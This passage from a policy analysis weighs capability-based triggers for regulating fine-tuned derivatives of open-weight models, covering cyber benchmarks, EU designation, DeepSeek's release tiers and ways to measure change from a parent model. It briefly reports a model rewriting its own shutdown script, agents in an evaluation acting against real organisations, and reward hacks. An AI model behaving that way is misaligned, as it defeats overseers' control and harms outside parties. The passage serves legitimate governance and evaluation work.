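| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 293 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, command-line work | 4.6% | 28.3% | 34.6% |

GLM-5.3 gained only seven points on CyberGym, where its predecessor already did well. It gained far more at exploitation, which is harder and more useful to an attacker, but it was still well behind GPT-5.6 Sol at it. Z.ai calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as post-training grew. If so, a modifier could add it without intending to. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai responded by holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards.

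Nothing suggests that the budget was small. Z.ai gives no compute figure, but in its launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), it credits "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them". It also isn't safe to assume that post-training uses little compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, says most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, but new methods began to change this in late 2024.

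GLM-5.3 is thus good evidence that post-training can add a lot of offensive skill to a fixed base model, but it is not evidence that a hobbyist could do the same. Z.ai was also improving its own model, so it was not a downstream modifier. A well-funded outsider might have tried something similar, and the EU's one-third rule would have left plenty of room to do so. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the first model in the series was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. If GLM-5.2's base model was trained on about as many, an outsider could train it on 9.5 trillion more before becoming a provider. That is over 70 times the most Li and colleagues can have used for any of their models.

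Outside researchers have checked some of Z.ai's figures. Li and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 on CyberGym and got 80.6%, four points below the company's score. They also placed it behind Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, while Z.ai had placed it ahead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the two models effectively tied on a general index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. The overall level therefore looks real, but gaps of a few points do not mean much. The doubling on ExploitBench is too large to dismiss on those grounds, although it comes from Z.ai's own tests.

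### Downloading a better model instead

Someone who wants a more capable attacking agent can also wait for the next open release. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

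The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. AISI says its version of the exercise has 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only a month after GLM-5.2 came out, so an attacker who switched models would have got six steps further without training anything.

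In these assessments the institutes tested models as their developers had released them, not derivatives. AISI adds that it made no special effort to improve the models' performance and so probably underestimated their capabilities slightly. Regulators can use its results to judge how capable a model is before anyone modifies it, but a capability trigger for modifiers depends on how much a modifier could add, which AISI did not measure.

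Li and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of starting model often matters more than the training. Their most improved model finished at 51.3% on CyberGym, still below the 54.5% that Qwen3.8-27B scored before training. Their best derivative, at 63.2%, trailed three unmodified open models that they ran the same way: DeepSeek-V4 Flash at 70.7%, GLM-5.3 at 80.6% and Kimi K3 at 82.9%. On ExploitBench, none of the three derivatives reached the top two of its five levels, which require more general control over the target. In a separate experiment, they trained a fourth Qwen model specifically on exploit development. Its score rose from 13% to 19%, but it didn't reach the top two levels either.

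Gains are also smaller on tasks other than the main test. The model that improved by 41.5 points on CyberGym improved by 13 points on capture-the-flag challenges. Some fine-tuning lowers scores. Li and colleagues compared two derivatives of another Qwen model, which had scored 19.7% on one set of these challenges. One derivative scored 23.4% and the other 4.8%. Still, cyber training can improve results beyond the main test. All three of the team's own models improved on both kinds of task, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on artificially generated agent runs improved results across several sets of challenges.

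Fine-tuning did make small models more capable. Li and colleagues' three derivatives ranked first on CyberGym among models of similar size. The model with the lowest starting score in their table had about a twentieth of GLM-5.3's parameters, and after training it could do half the tasks. A model that size needs far less hardware, so more people can run it privately and an attacker can run many copies at once. Comparing a derivative only with the best open model of any size would miss this change.

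The results therefore support applying a capability trigger both to small teams that bring a compact model close to the performance of much larger ones, as Li and colleagues did, and to companies that could afford post-training on the scale of GLM-5.3 and still stay under the one-third rule. Many other people make modest changes to a strong open model that already had most of its dangerous capability when they downloaded it. A trigger that didn't account for the model's starting capability would hold them responsible for the upstream developer's work.

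## Triggers set at a fixed level of capability

The simplest alternative to counting compute is to choose a level of capability and apply the duty to every model that reaches it, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A lawmaker can define the level by naming an ability, such as completing a cyberattack without human help, by setting a benchmark score, or by comparing the model with the most advanced models at the time. Developers' internal safety policies often name abilities. EU law and the release policy that DeepSeek published in December 2026 compare models with each other.

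### Named abilities

One AI developer's *Safety and Security Framework* sets its cyber threshold at attacks so sophisticated that they usually require well-resourced human experts. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set its "High" level for cybersecurity at a model that could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice.

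Definitions like these are closely tied to the harm that worries lawmakers, and they can single out one dangerous skill in an otherwise ordinary model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) argues that policy for open models should evaluate and control specific high-risk capabilities instead of entire models. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives a reason to treat skills separately, saying that better offensive cyber capability raises the risk of an AI escaping control but hardly changes the risk of bioterrorism.

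Nobody can test a model against such a definition until someone specifies the details. "Completes a cyberattack unaided" leaves open how well defended the target is, how much the tester may spend, and how many attempts the model gets. The number of attempts alone can determine the result. An agent that succeeds one time in ten will usually fail a test that allows a single attempt, but it has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts. Two honest testers could therefore disagree about whether the same derivative "can" carry out the attack.

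Comparisons with human experts also drift, because the experts get better tools. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoided this in its threshold for AI self-improvement by using 2024 as a fixed baseline. A model reached "High" if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Only OpenAI can apply this baseline, because a modifier in another country cannot know how productive OpenAI's staff were in 2024. A law would need a baseline that outsiders could check.

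### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score removes most of this vagueness. If the law named a public test, a version and a testing procedure, modifiers could find out for themselves whether the law covered them. Choosing the threshold score is the hard part. The table applies three possible thresholds to CyberGym results from Li and colleagues, who trained the three derivatives and ran all seven models themselves.

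| Model | Score | Over 50%? | Over 60%? | Over 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 50.1% | yes | no | no |
| Derivative of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 51.3% | yes | no | no |
| Qwen3.8-27B, unmodified | 54.5% | yes | no | no |
| Derivative of Qwen3.8-27B | 63.2% | yes | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, unmodified | 70.7% | yes | yes | no |
| GLM-5.3, unmodified | 80.6% | yes | yes | yes |
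| Kimi K3, unmodified | 82.9% | yes | yes | yes |

No threshold covers all three derivatives while excluding all four unmodified models. A 60% threshold misses the derivative of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which gained the most from training. The same threshold covers someone who downloads GLM-5.3 and fine-tunes it to write in a different tone, as long as the model keeps its cyber skill. A score measures a model's final capability, regardless of whether the original developer or the fine-tuner produced it.

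A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Leading open models trailed closed ones by only four to seven months in AISI's mid-2026 cyber tests. If a legislature set the threshold at the level of today's best closed models, open models would probably pass it within about half a year, and most of their derivatives would then exceed it too. New York's RAISE Act took six months just to get from the legislature's vote to the governor's signature. A regulator could revise the threshold more often than a legislature can, but modifiers would then have to keep up with the revisions.

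A reasonable argument for keeping the threshold fixed is that if a model that scores 60% can do real damage, it can still do that damage after better models appear, at least until defenders fix the flaws it can exploit. Lawmakers might raise the threshold to keep the number of regulated people manageable, but that would not be evidence that the risk had fallen.

### The EU's comparison with the most advanced models

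The EU AI Act sets its capability level relative to other models rather than at a fixed number. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. Article 51 classifies any general-purpose model with such capabilities as a systemic-risk model. The legal test is therefore capability, and the 10^25 FLOP threshold is a proxy for it.

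The procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page begins with the provider's duty to notify the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities. The wording does not limit this duty to providers above the compute line, so a provider below it could also have to notify the Commission because of what its model can do. To know whether it must, the provider would have to compare its model with the world's best, some of which it can test only through a paid service, if at all.

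The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. The panel can send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission must then judge whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

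- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used in training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

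For models that underlie AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". That makes designation the closest thing in EU law to a capability trigger for agents. The Commission could also add a specific measure of cyber capability or autonomy to the criteria through a delegated act, which is quicker than changing the Act itself.

Most of the criteria would still count against designating a small open derivative. Li and colleagues' derivative of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters and needed little compute. People who download a model do not register as users, so the two measures of reach would be low or zero even if thousands of people ran it. Only the evaluation results would favour designation, and its score of 51.3% on CyberGym is well below those of the most advanced models. A company that gave somebody else's open model as much post-training as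 GLM-5.3 received would be a much likelier candidate.

Even then, the Commission would have to decide whom to hold responsible. The systemic-risk duties fall on the provider, and an outsider who brought an open model close to the frontier while staying under the one-third limit would normally not count as a provider. The Commission could depart from that limit, but it would then be acting against someone who had followed its published guidance. In effect, the EU has a capability trigger for models and a compute trigger for the people who modify them, and a modifier has to meet the compute trigger first.

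It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model based on its capability. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, and an entry on that list would settle the matter. In preparation, the Commission brought together outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to develop methods for deciding when a model might pose systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

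Designation is easier for small actors than a rule that applies automatically, which requires thousands of modifiers to each work out whether they are covered. When the regulator designates a model, it sends its decision to the person responsible, and everyone else can carry on. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons, such as evidence that the model has fallen far behind the frontier.

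The drawback of designation is delay, because the Commission has to learn that the derivative model exists, gather evidence and reach a decision. By then, anyone who wanted the weights may have them. Designation can still impose duties on future versions, but it will usually come too late to stop a release.

### DeepSeek's release tiers

DeepSeek, whose open models many people modify, adopted a more detailed comparison on 3 December 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), which describes the company's twelve-page policy summary, DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models. It will make separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself. A model that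 is mediocre overall can therefore still rank in the top tier for cyberattacks.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", mitigations, testing without guardrails, approval by an ethics committee |
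| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | No release unless the analysis shows a documented safety margin below the red lines; committee approval |

The two reference points improve on the EU's single comparison. Because nobody can supervise the users of downloaded weights, an open model can add risk well before it matches the best closed models, and L2 covers that range. L1 assumes that an attacker would download a better existing open model instead. That assumption is less convincing for compact models, because they need less hardware.

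Which tier a model falls into depends heavily on the choice of test. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just above the 83.6% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading closed model. That would make it L3 for cyberattacks. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5%, which would make it L2 at most. Li and colleagues measured its CyberGym score at 80.6%, which would put it below GPT-5.6 Sol on that test as well. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, so its staff would have to decide which of these results to believe. That may produce better decisions than a formula would, but a modifier trying to apply the same standard on their own would be guessing at the model's tier.

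The boundaries also move whenever someone else releases a model. In the simulated attack on a company network that AISI and CAISI used, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17. Suppose this exercise alone determined the tier and DeepSeek had a model that reached step 14. The model would have been L2 while GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model and L1 once Kimi K3 was out. DeepSeek could then have released it under the standard procedure without making it any safer.

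If competing companies repeated this over several releases, the permitted level could rise a little at a time, which is the danger Wallace and colleagues warned of when they tested gpt-oss. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this in two ways. First, any model that would itself raise the open-weight level is L2 or L3 and needs the red-line analysis, which compares it with a level of harm rather than with other models. Second, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, Cheng's (2026) report for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, the company will record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. The red lines are thus a fixed threshold, defined by named abilities, beneath the moving tiers. Their effectiveness depends largely on how DeepSeek draws them, and the company has not promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses for L3 models.

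Testing without guardrails is the part of the policy most relevant to derivatives. The filters on DeepSeek's own servers do not come with the downloaded weights, so a test of the hosted service can make the open model look safer than it is. In an outside evaluation that Concordia AI published about a week before the policy, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

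But removing external filters is a milder test than the further training that Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss. DeepSeek's tiers describe the model as released. If DeepSeek releases an L2 model and a modifier then trains it to L3 in cyberattacks, the modifier has no duty under the policy, which is internal. Cheng writes that DeepSeek plans to follow public reports about its released models and take feedback, and that its licence terms cover the listed harms, but it cannot take the weights back.

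The approving committee is also internal. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that its seven or more members come from departments such as management, safety, legal and product, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest. A regulator could borrow the tiers and avoid this weakness by having outsiders assign them, but it would then need outsiders to assign tiers for modifiers too.

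### American proposals that define scope by ability

In the United States, some recent proposals also define their scope by ability, but with much heavier consequences. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI as well as systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason magazine objected in November that this would criminalise existing AI.

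The sponsors have a reason to look for precursors, since a ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late. The objection is still serious for any list of traits, because a trait such as autonomy comes in degrees. Surge AI's derivative finished more of the very long SWE-Marathon tasks than the open model it started from, but both have some autonomy. A law that applies whenever a trait is present covers both models and everyone who fine-tunes either of them. If the law instead limits how much of the trait a model may have, it needs a test and a threshold, which have the same problems as a benchmark score.

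An overly broad rule also does more harm as a ban than as a registration requirement. A student who has to register a harmless derivative loses an afternoon, whereas an equally broad ban would make the student's project illegal. A vague or low capability level may therefore be tolerable for a light duty such as registration but indefensible for a ban.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed something narrower. In September 2026, he called for the AI industry to slow down and asked for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). On 30 November, according to Liu, he suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines legislation under which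 frontier labs would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei's proposal would regulate the leading developers based on their models' ability to speed up AI research. It would be fairly easy to administer, because regulators can ask a handful of companies how they use their newest models. But it would do little about derivative models. A small team that trains an open model to write exploits is not a frontier lab, and its model could be dangerous even if it couldn't help design a successor. Amodei's proposal and a trigger for modifiers address different risks, so a legislature that adopted one would still have to decide about the other.

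### Derivatives that inherit the capability

Under any of these triggers, a derivative of an open model may reach the level only because its parent already had. Kimi K3 was near the frontier from the start. In July 2026 it beat every rival in blind tests by developers on a leaderboard for frontend coding, the programming of what users see on a website, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July. A law covering any model that matched the most advanced ones at frontend coding would have covered practically every derivative of Kimi K3 from that day on, including copies merely compressed to save memory.

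A fixed capability threshold could quickly bring many models under the law. If one popular parent model crossed the threshold and attracted even a tenth as many new derivatives as the Qwen family does, the law would cover more than 500 additional models a month, though few of their makers would have added anything dangerous.

A fixed level still catches modifiers who remove a highly capable model's refusals, because their derivative remains as capable as the parent. But it also covers everyone else who modifies such a model, so it makes sense only if the duty for an unremarkable derivative is very light. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for matching the conditions of an open model's release to its assessed risk. A regulator could grade modifiers' duties in the same way, asking most of them only to name the parent and describe the change.

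Inheritance also reduces the testing needed to apply a fixed level. If the law used a 60% threshold on CyberGym, nobody who lightly modified GLM-5.3 would need to run the test. The parent's score of about 80% would be enough to presume that the derivative was covered, and a modifier who disagreed could run the test to show otherwise. Someone who adapted a model scoring 10% to summarise legal documents could reasonably presume that it was not covered. Testing would matter most for people who start with a model below the threshold and train it for related skills, such as the makers of the Qwen3.8-27B derivative.

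## Triggers set by change from the original model

A regulator could also measure how much a derivative differs from its parent and impose the duty only when the difference is large. A threshold of a five-point gain on CyberGym would cover all three of Li and colleagues' derivatives and none of the unmodified models. No fixed score could separate the two groups. The threshold would also exempt anyone who fine-tuned a strong model without adding to its cyber skill. But the size of the gain is a poor guide to how dangerous the derivative is. A 20-point threshold would miss the derivative of Qwen3.8-27B, which gained the least of the three but scored the highest.

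The European Commission has a rule of this kind, under which a modifier who causes a "significant change" in a model becomes a provider, but it applies the rule by counting compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) works out how to measure the change itself. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and do not speak for the Commission.

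### Comparing capability profiles

Their preferred method gives each model a profile that scores four broad abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Examiners rate every test question for how much of each ability it demands. A model's score for an ability then depends on how demanding the questions can become before the model starts to fail.

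If the original model has levels C₁ to Cₙ and the derivative has levels D₁ to Dₙ, there are two simple ways to express the distance between them:

L1 = |C₁ − D₁| + |C₂ − D₂| + … + |Cₙ − Dₙ|

L∞ = the largest single difference |Cᵢ − Dᵢ|

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it takes every ability into account and because, under some conditions, the distances from successive modifications add up. They set no threshold. They regard the choice of threshold as a policy decision that may require data they did not have on how many derivatives each option would cover.

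Suppose derivative A improves by 0.3 in each of the four abilities, and derivative B improves by 1.0 in one and not at all in the others. Which derivative has changed more from the original model depends on the choice of distance.

| | Derivative A | Derivative B |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in the four abilities | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| L1 distance | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| L∞ distance | 0.3 | 1.0 |

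An L1 threshold of 1.1 catches A and misses B. An L∞ threshold of 0.5 does the opposite.

A model fine-tuned narrowly for cyberattacks may look like model B. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues did not measure profiles of this kind, but their most improved model gained about three times as much on CyberGym as on capture-the-flag challenges. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that profiles suit a regulator who wants to catch broad changes, not one concerned about a model getting better at a few specific tasks. They were asked when a derivative becomes a new general-purpose model, and their preference for profiles makes sense for that question but doesn't carry over to a law about hacking.

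Both distances also ignore the direction of the change. A derivative that lost 0.3 in every ability would be as far from its parent as A is. Compressing a model usually makes it somewhat less capable, so a hobbyist who compressed one to run on a laptop could come under the law because of that loss. A trigger based on risk should count only gains in ability.

The obvious fix for B is to add cyber skill and autonomy to the profile. Its four current abilities come from a list of fourteen that includes planning and sequential decision-making. Pacchiardi and colleagues think using only four makes the method slightly less sensitive. The loss of sensitivity is probably larger for agents, because agentic fine-tuning is meant in large part to improve planning.

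Adding abilities to an L1 sum does not help by itself, however. If B's whole gain of 1.0 were in cyber skill, its L1 distance would still be 1.0, below the threshold. The sum would also become noisier, because a measurement error in either direction can add to it. Separate limits for cyber skill and autonomy would be better, so that a gain of 0.5 in either was enough. Somebody would first have to assemble security tasks and rate their difficulty. ExploitBench, which already sorts results into five levels, might be a place to start.

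### Comparing answers one by one

The other direct method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), which other researchers had developed for comparing pairs of models:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that both models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is the agreement between two independent models with the same accuracies as these. If the accuracies are p and q and every question has k options, expected agreement equals pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(k − 1). CAPA ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and is 0 for two independent models. A derivative would count as new if its CAPA with the original model fell below a set value.

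In another invented case, a test has ten questions with four options each. The original model answers five correctly. The derivative answers those five and three others correctly, and both models choose the same wrong option on the remaining two. They agree on seven of the ten questions, so observed agreement is 0.7. Expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.43, which gives a CAPA of about 0.47.

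CAPA and the profiles can give different results. A derivative might get different questions right from its parent but at the same overall rate, which lowers CAPA and leaves the profile unchanged. It might also match its parent on everything except the hardest questions and do far better on those, so that its profile changes while CAPA remains high. The second case is more worrying for security, since the hardest tasks are often the ones that matter to an attacker.

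CAPA's advantage is that a regulator can aim it at one field by choosing the questions, which would be useful for a cyber trigger. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this dependence on the chosen questions a drawback for their own purpose, because covering everything a general-purpose model does would take an impractical number of benchmarks. CAPA is harder to apply when a model has to write an exploit, because there is no list of options to choose from and two attempts by the same model will rarely produce identical code. CAPA's developers proposed a version for open-ended answers but did not test it.

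### Proxies for the change

Measuring a derivative's behaviour takes effort, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider features of the modification that might predict that behaviour: its cost, compute, amount and variety of data, and the size of the update to the weights. They found no basis for trusting any of these without experiments. An adapter, for instance, takes less compute to train than a full set of weights, so equal compute can produce unequal changes. Removing a skill is also much easier than adding one.

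One study proposes that researchers apply one kind of modification at many strengths to several models, measure how much each model's profile changes, and set a threshold for a proxy only if the proxy predicts that change well. The European Commission says the collection that includes this study informed its 2025 guidelines, but the guidelines still use a compute proxy, the one-third rule.

Williams and colleagues describe a hybrid called the compute-equivalent gain, which is the extra training compute the original model would have needed to improve as much as the derivative did. If a modifier used 10^21 FLOP for an improvement that would otherwise have taken 10^24, the trigger would count the larger figure. This would catch efficient fine-tuning that an ordinary compute count misses, and it reduces the change to one number. But someone still has to test the derivative and then estimate the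 compute for a training run that never happened, and Williams and colleagues warn that the result is difficult to measure and interpret.

### Relying on a parent that has already been tested

EU rules already let some developers rely on a comparison with an earlier model. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, which is for providers of systemic-risk models, reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model.

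To serve as a reference, a model must either have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The company relying on it must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
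- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model can qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk. Where the model qualifies, the company does not have to bring in outside evaluators, but it must still justify the comparison in its own report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

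The provision fits a developer with a family of models. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that shows its Opus model to be safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet. Few outsiders will need the provision, since the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

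A modifier who did become a systemic-risk provider would find it hard to use the comparison with a reference model. The European Commission presumes that a company knows a model well enough if it has everything a full assessment requires. A modifier already has the weights, but the rest, such as details of the training data and the safeguards, has to come from the upstream developer. A company that knows less about the reference model must also leave a wider safety margin, so a small modifier could fail the comparison even if its changes had not made the model more dangerous. Anyone who trained a model to be better at hacking would probably, and rightly, fail the benchmark condition for cyberattacks.

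The same structure could still work in a lighter law for modifiers. The upstream developer would do the full assessment, and the modifier would run a few quick tests to show that the derivative was no more capable than the original in the areas that matter. Since only increases in capability count, people who only compressed a model would be unlikely to face further requirements.

### Generic drugs and modified aircraft

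Medicine and aviation have long had rules for products that build on somebody else's approved design. Williams and colleagues note that the maker of a generic drug must show that the drug is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. They suggest that a downstream developer could similarly show that a derivative meets the same safety benchmarks as its parent. This suits developers who want to leave the model's dangerous abilities alone, but it suits agentic fine-tuning less well, because fine-tuners are trying to improve on the original rather than reproduce it as a generic manufacturer does.

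The European rules for changing an approved drug are a closer match. A company only has to notify the regulator of a minor change, such as a small adjustment to manufacturing, but it needs approval in advance for a major change that could affect safety, quality or effectiveness.

In aviation, a company that wants to alter an aircraft it did not design, for example by fitting new wingtips to save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate. It has to test the alteration and show how it affects the original aircraft, but it does not have to have the whole aircraft certified again, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). If the change is so extensive that it calls for a substantially complete investigation, the company needs a new type certificate under *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000), a rule in the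 eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

This division of labour suits small modifiers, who could never afford to assess an entire model. But it relies on engineers knowing which parts of an aircraft a change affects, and fine-tuning can also improve skills it didn't target. Surge AI trained its model on ordinary software tasks, and the model also got better at building complete systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. A modifier therefore can't safely test only the skill it meant to improve. Both comparisons also assume that somebody examined the original product, which may not be true of an open model.

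### Small steps and the choice of baseline

The FAA says it needed a new rule for aviation products in 2000 because incremental changes had "accumulated into significant differences from the original product". The agency now considers a change together with all previous relevant design changes when judging whether it is significant.

A chain of modifiers could get around a distance threshold, much as it could get around the one-third rule. Suppose the threshold is an L1 distance of 1.1, and three people in turn each raise a model's cyber level by 0.4. If each person compares their version with the one they downloaded, nobody crosses the threshold, yet the final model is 1.2 from the original.

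L1 distance makes the running total easy to keep. If each step raises the same ability, or each affects a different one, the distances add up exactly to the total change. But if one person raises cyber skill by 0.4 and the next lowers it by 0.4, the recorded steps add up to 0.8 although the model is back where it began. Apart from measurement error, the sum can overstate the total change but never understate it. A modifier could therefore skip the comparison with the original if the chain's sum is below the threshold. To avoid holding the last person responsible for everyone else's work, the law could also require that their own step exceed some minimum before the trigger applies.

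These triggers depend on knowing which model is the original and what it scored. On the DeepSWE benchmark, Surge AI's derivative scored 12.4 points above its parent's public score, but 16.9 points above the parent's score in the team's own tests. With a 15-point threshold, the choice of baseline would decide whether the law applied. A modifier trying to stay below the threshold could test the parent thoroughly and the derivative carelessly. The regulator could prevent some of this by requiring the same software, budget and number of attempts for both. A derivative made by merging two models has two parents, so the law would have to specify which one to use as the baseline, perhaps the more capable one.

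### Safeguards that change while capability does not

Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's tendencies, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding tendencies to the profile but leave the work to others. The Code's third condition covers tendencies and safeguards, but only differences the company knows about, and someone who weakened a model's refusals by accident may not know they did so.

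A capability test detects the loss of refusals only if examiners test the original model with its refusals intact. For example, much of the apparent gain in biology from fine-tuning gpt-oss would disappear if examiners compared the fine-tuned model with a version of the original that already answered everything.

A regulator could compare the modified model with the original on both capability and safeguards. To find added capability, examiners would get the best performance they can from each model and compare the results. To find weakened safeguards, they would give both models, as released, the same harmful requests and compare how often each refuses. The second comparison would catch a modifier who removed refusals without adding capability.

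## Testing autonomy and cyber skill, and what it costs

Any capability trigger, whether it uses a fixed level or a gain over the parent model, needs a test score. Testers can score a chatbot by grading its answers to multiple-choice questions. Testing an agent takes much longer, because each task might take a person hours, and the testers have to supply a working computer, tools and sometimes a network to attack.

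### From a set of tasks to a score

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one such examination from start to finish. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, begins with tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a goal that a program can check. The suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

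The examiners run each task in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that holds the files and programs the task requires. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a desktop, keeps the agent in one sandbox and the task in another, so the same agent can be tested on several benchmarks and cannot interfere with the scoring.

Cyber tests need stronger containment. AISI had given agents internet access in one evaluation because a real attacker would have it. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and AISI found that some agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing about two months later, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs the tests, as its *Building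 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. Few people who fine-tune models have a security team to notice such a problem, so a law requiring thousands of them to test their derivatives for hacking ability could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

The examiners next connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes the results back. For an open model, METR also has to find a company that will run it correctly and keep no record of the private tasks. Such companies offer popular open models, but examiners would probably have to host a little-known fine-tuned version themselves.

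The next step is elicitation, in which METR tries the agent on a small set of practice tasks, picks the scaffold that suits it and fixes failures unrelated to ability, such as a badly formatted command. METR keeps the practice tasks separate from the real test so that these adjustments do not inflate the score.

For the real test, METR runs the agent six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, with limits on time and tokens. This should take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and METR has to start again.

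Scoring is partly automatic, but METR's staff also look for reward hacks, in which the agent passes the check without doing the work. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them. The whole process usually takes METR one to two weeks. The checks can also be poor. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) mentions a customer-service benchmark on which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

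### Time horizons

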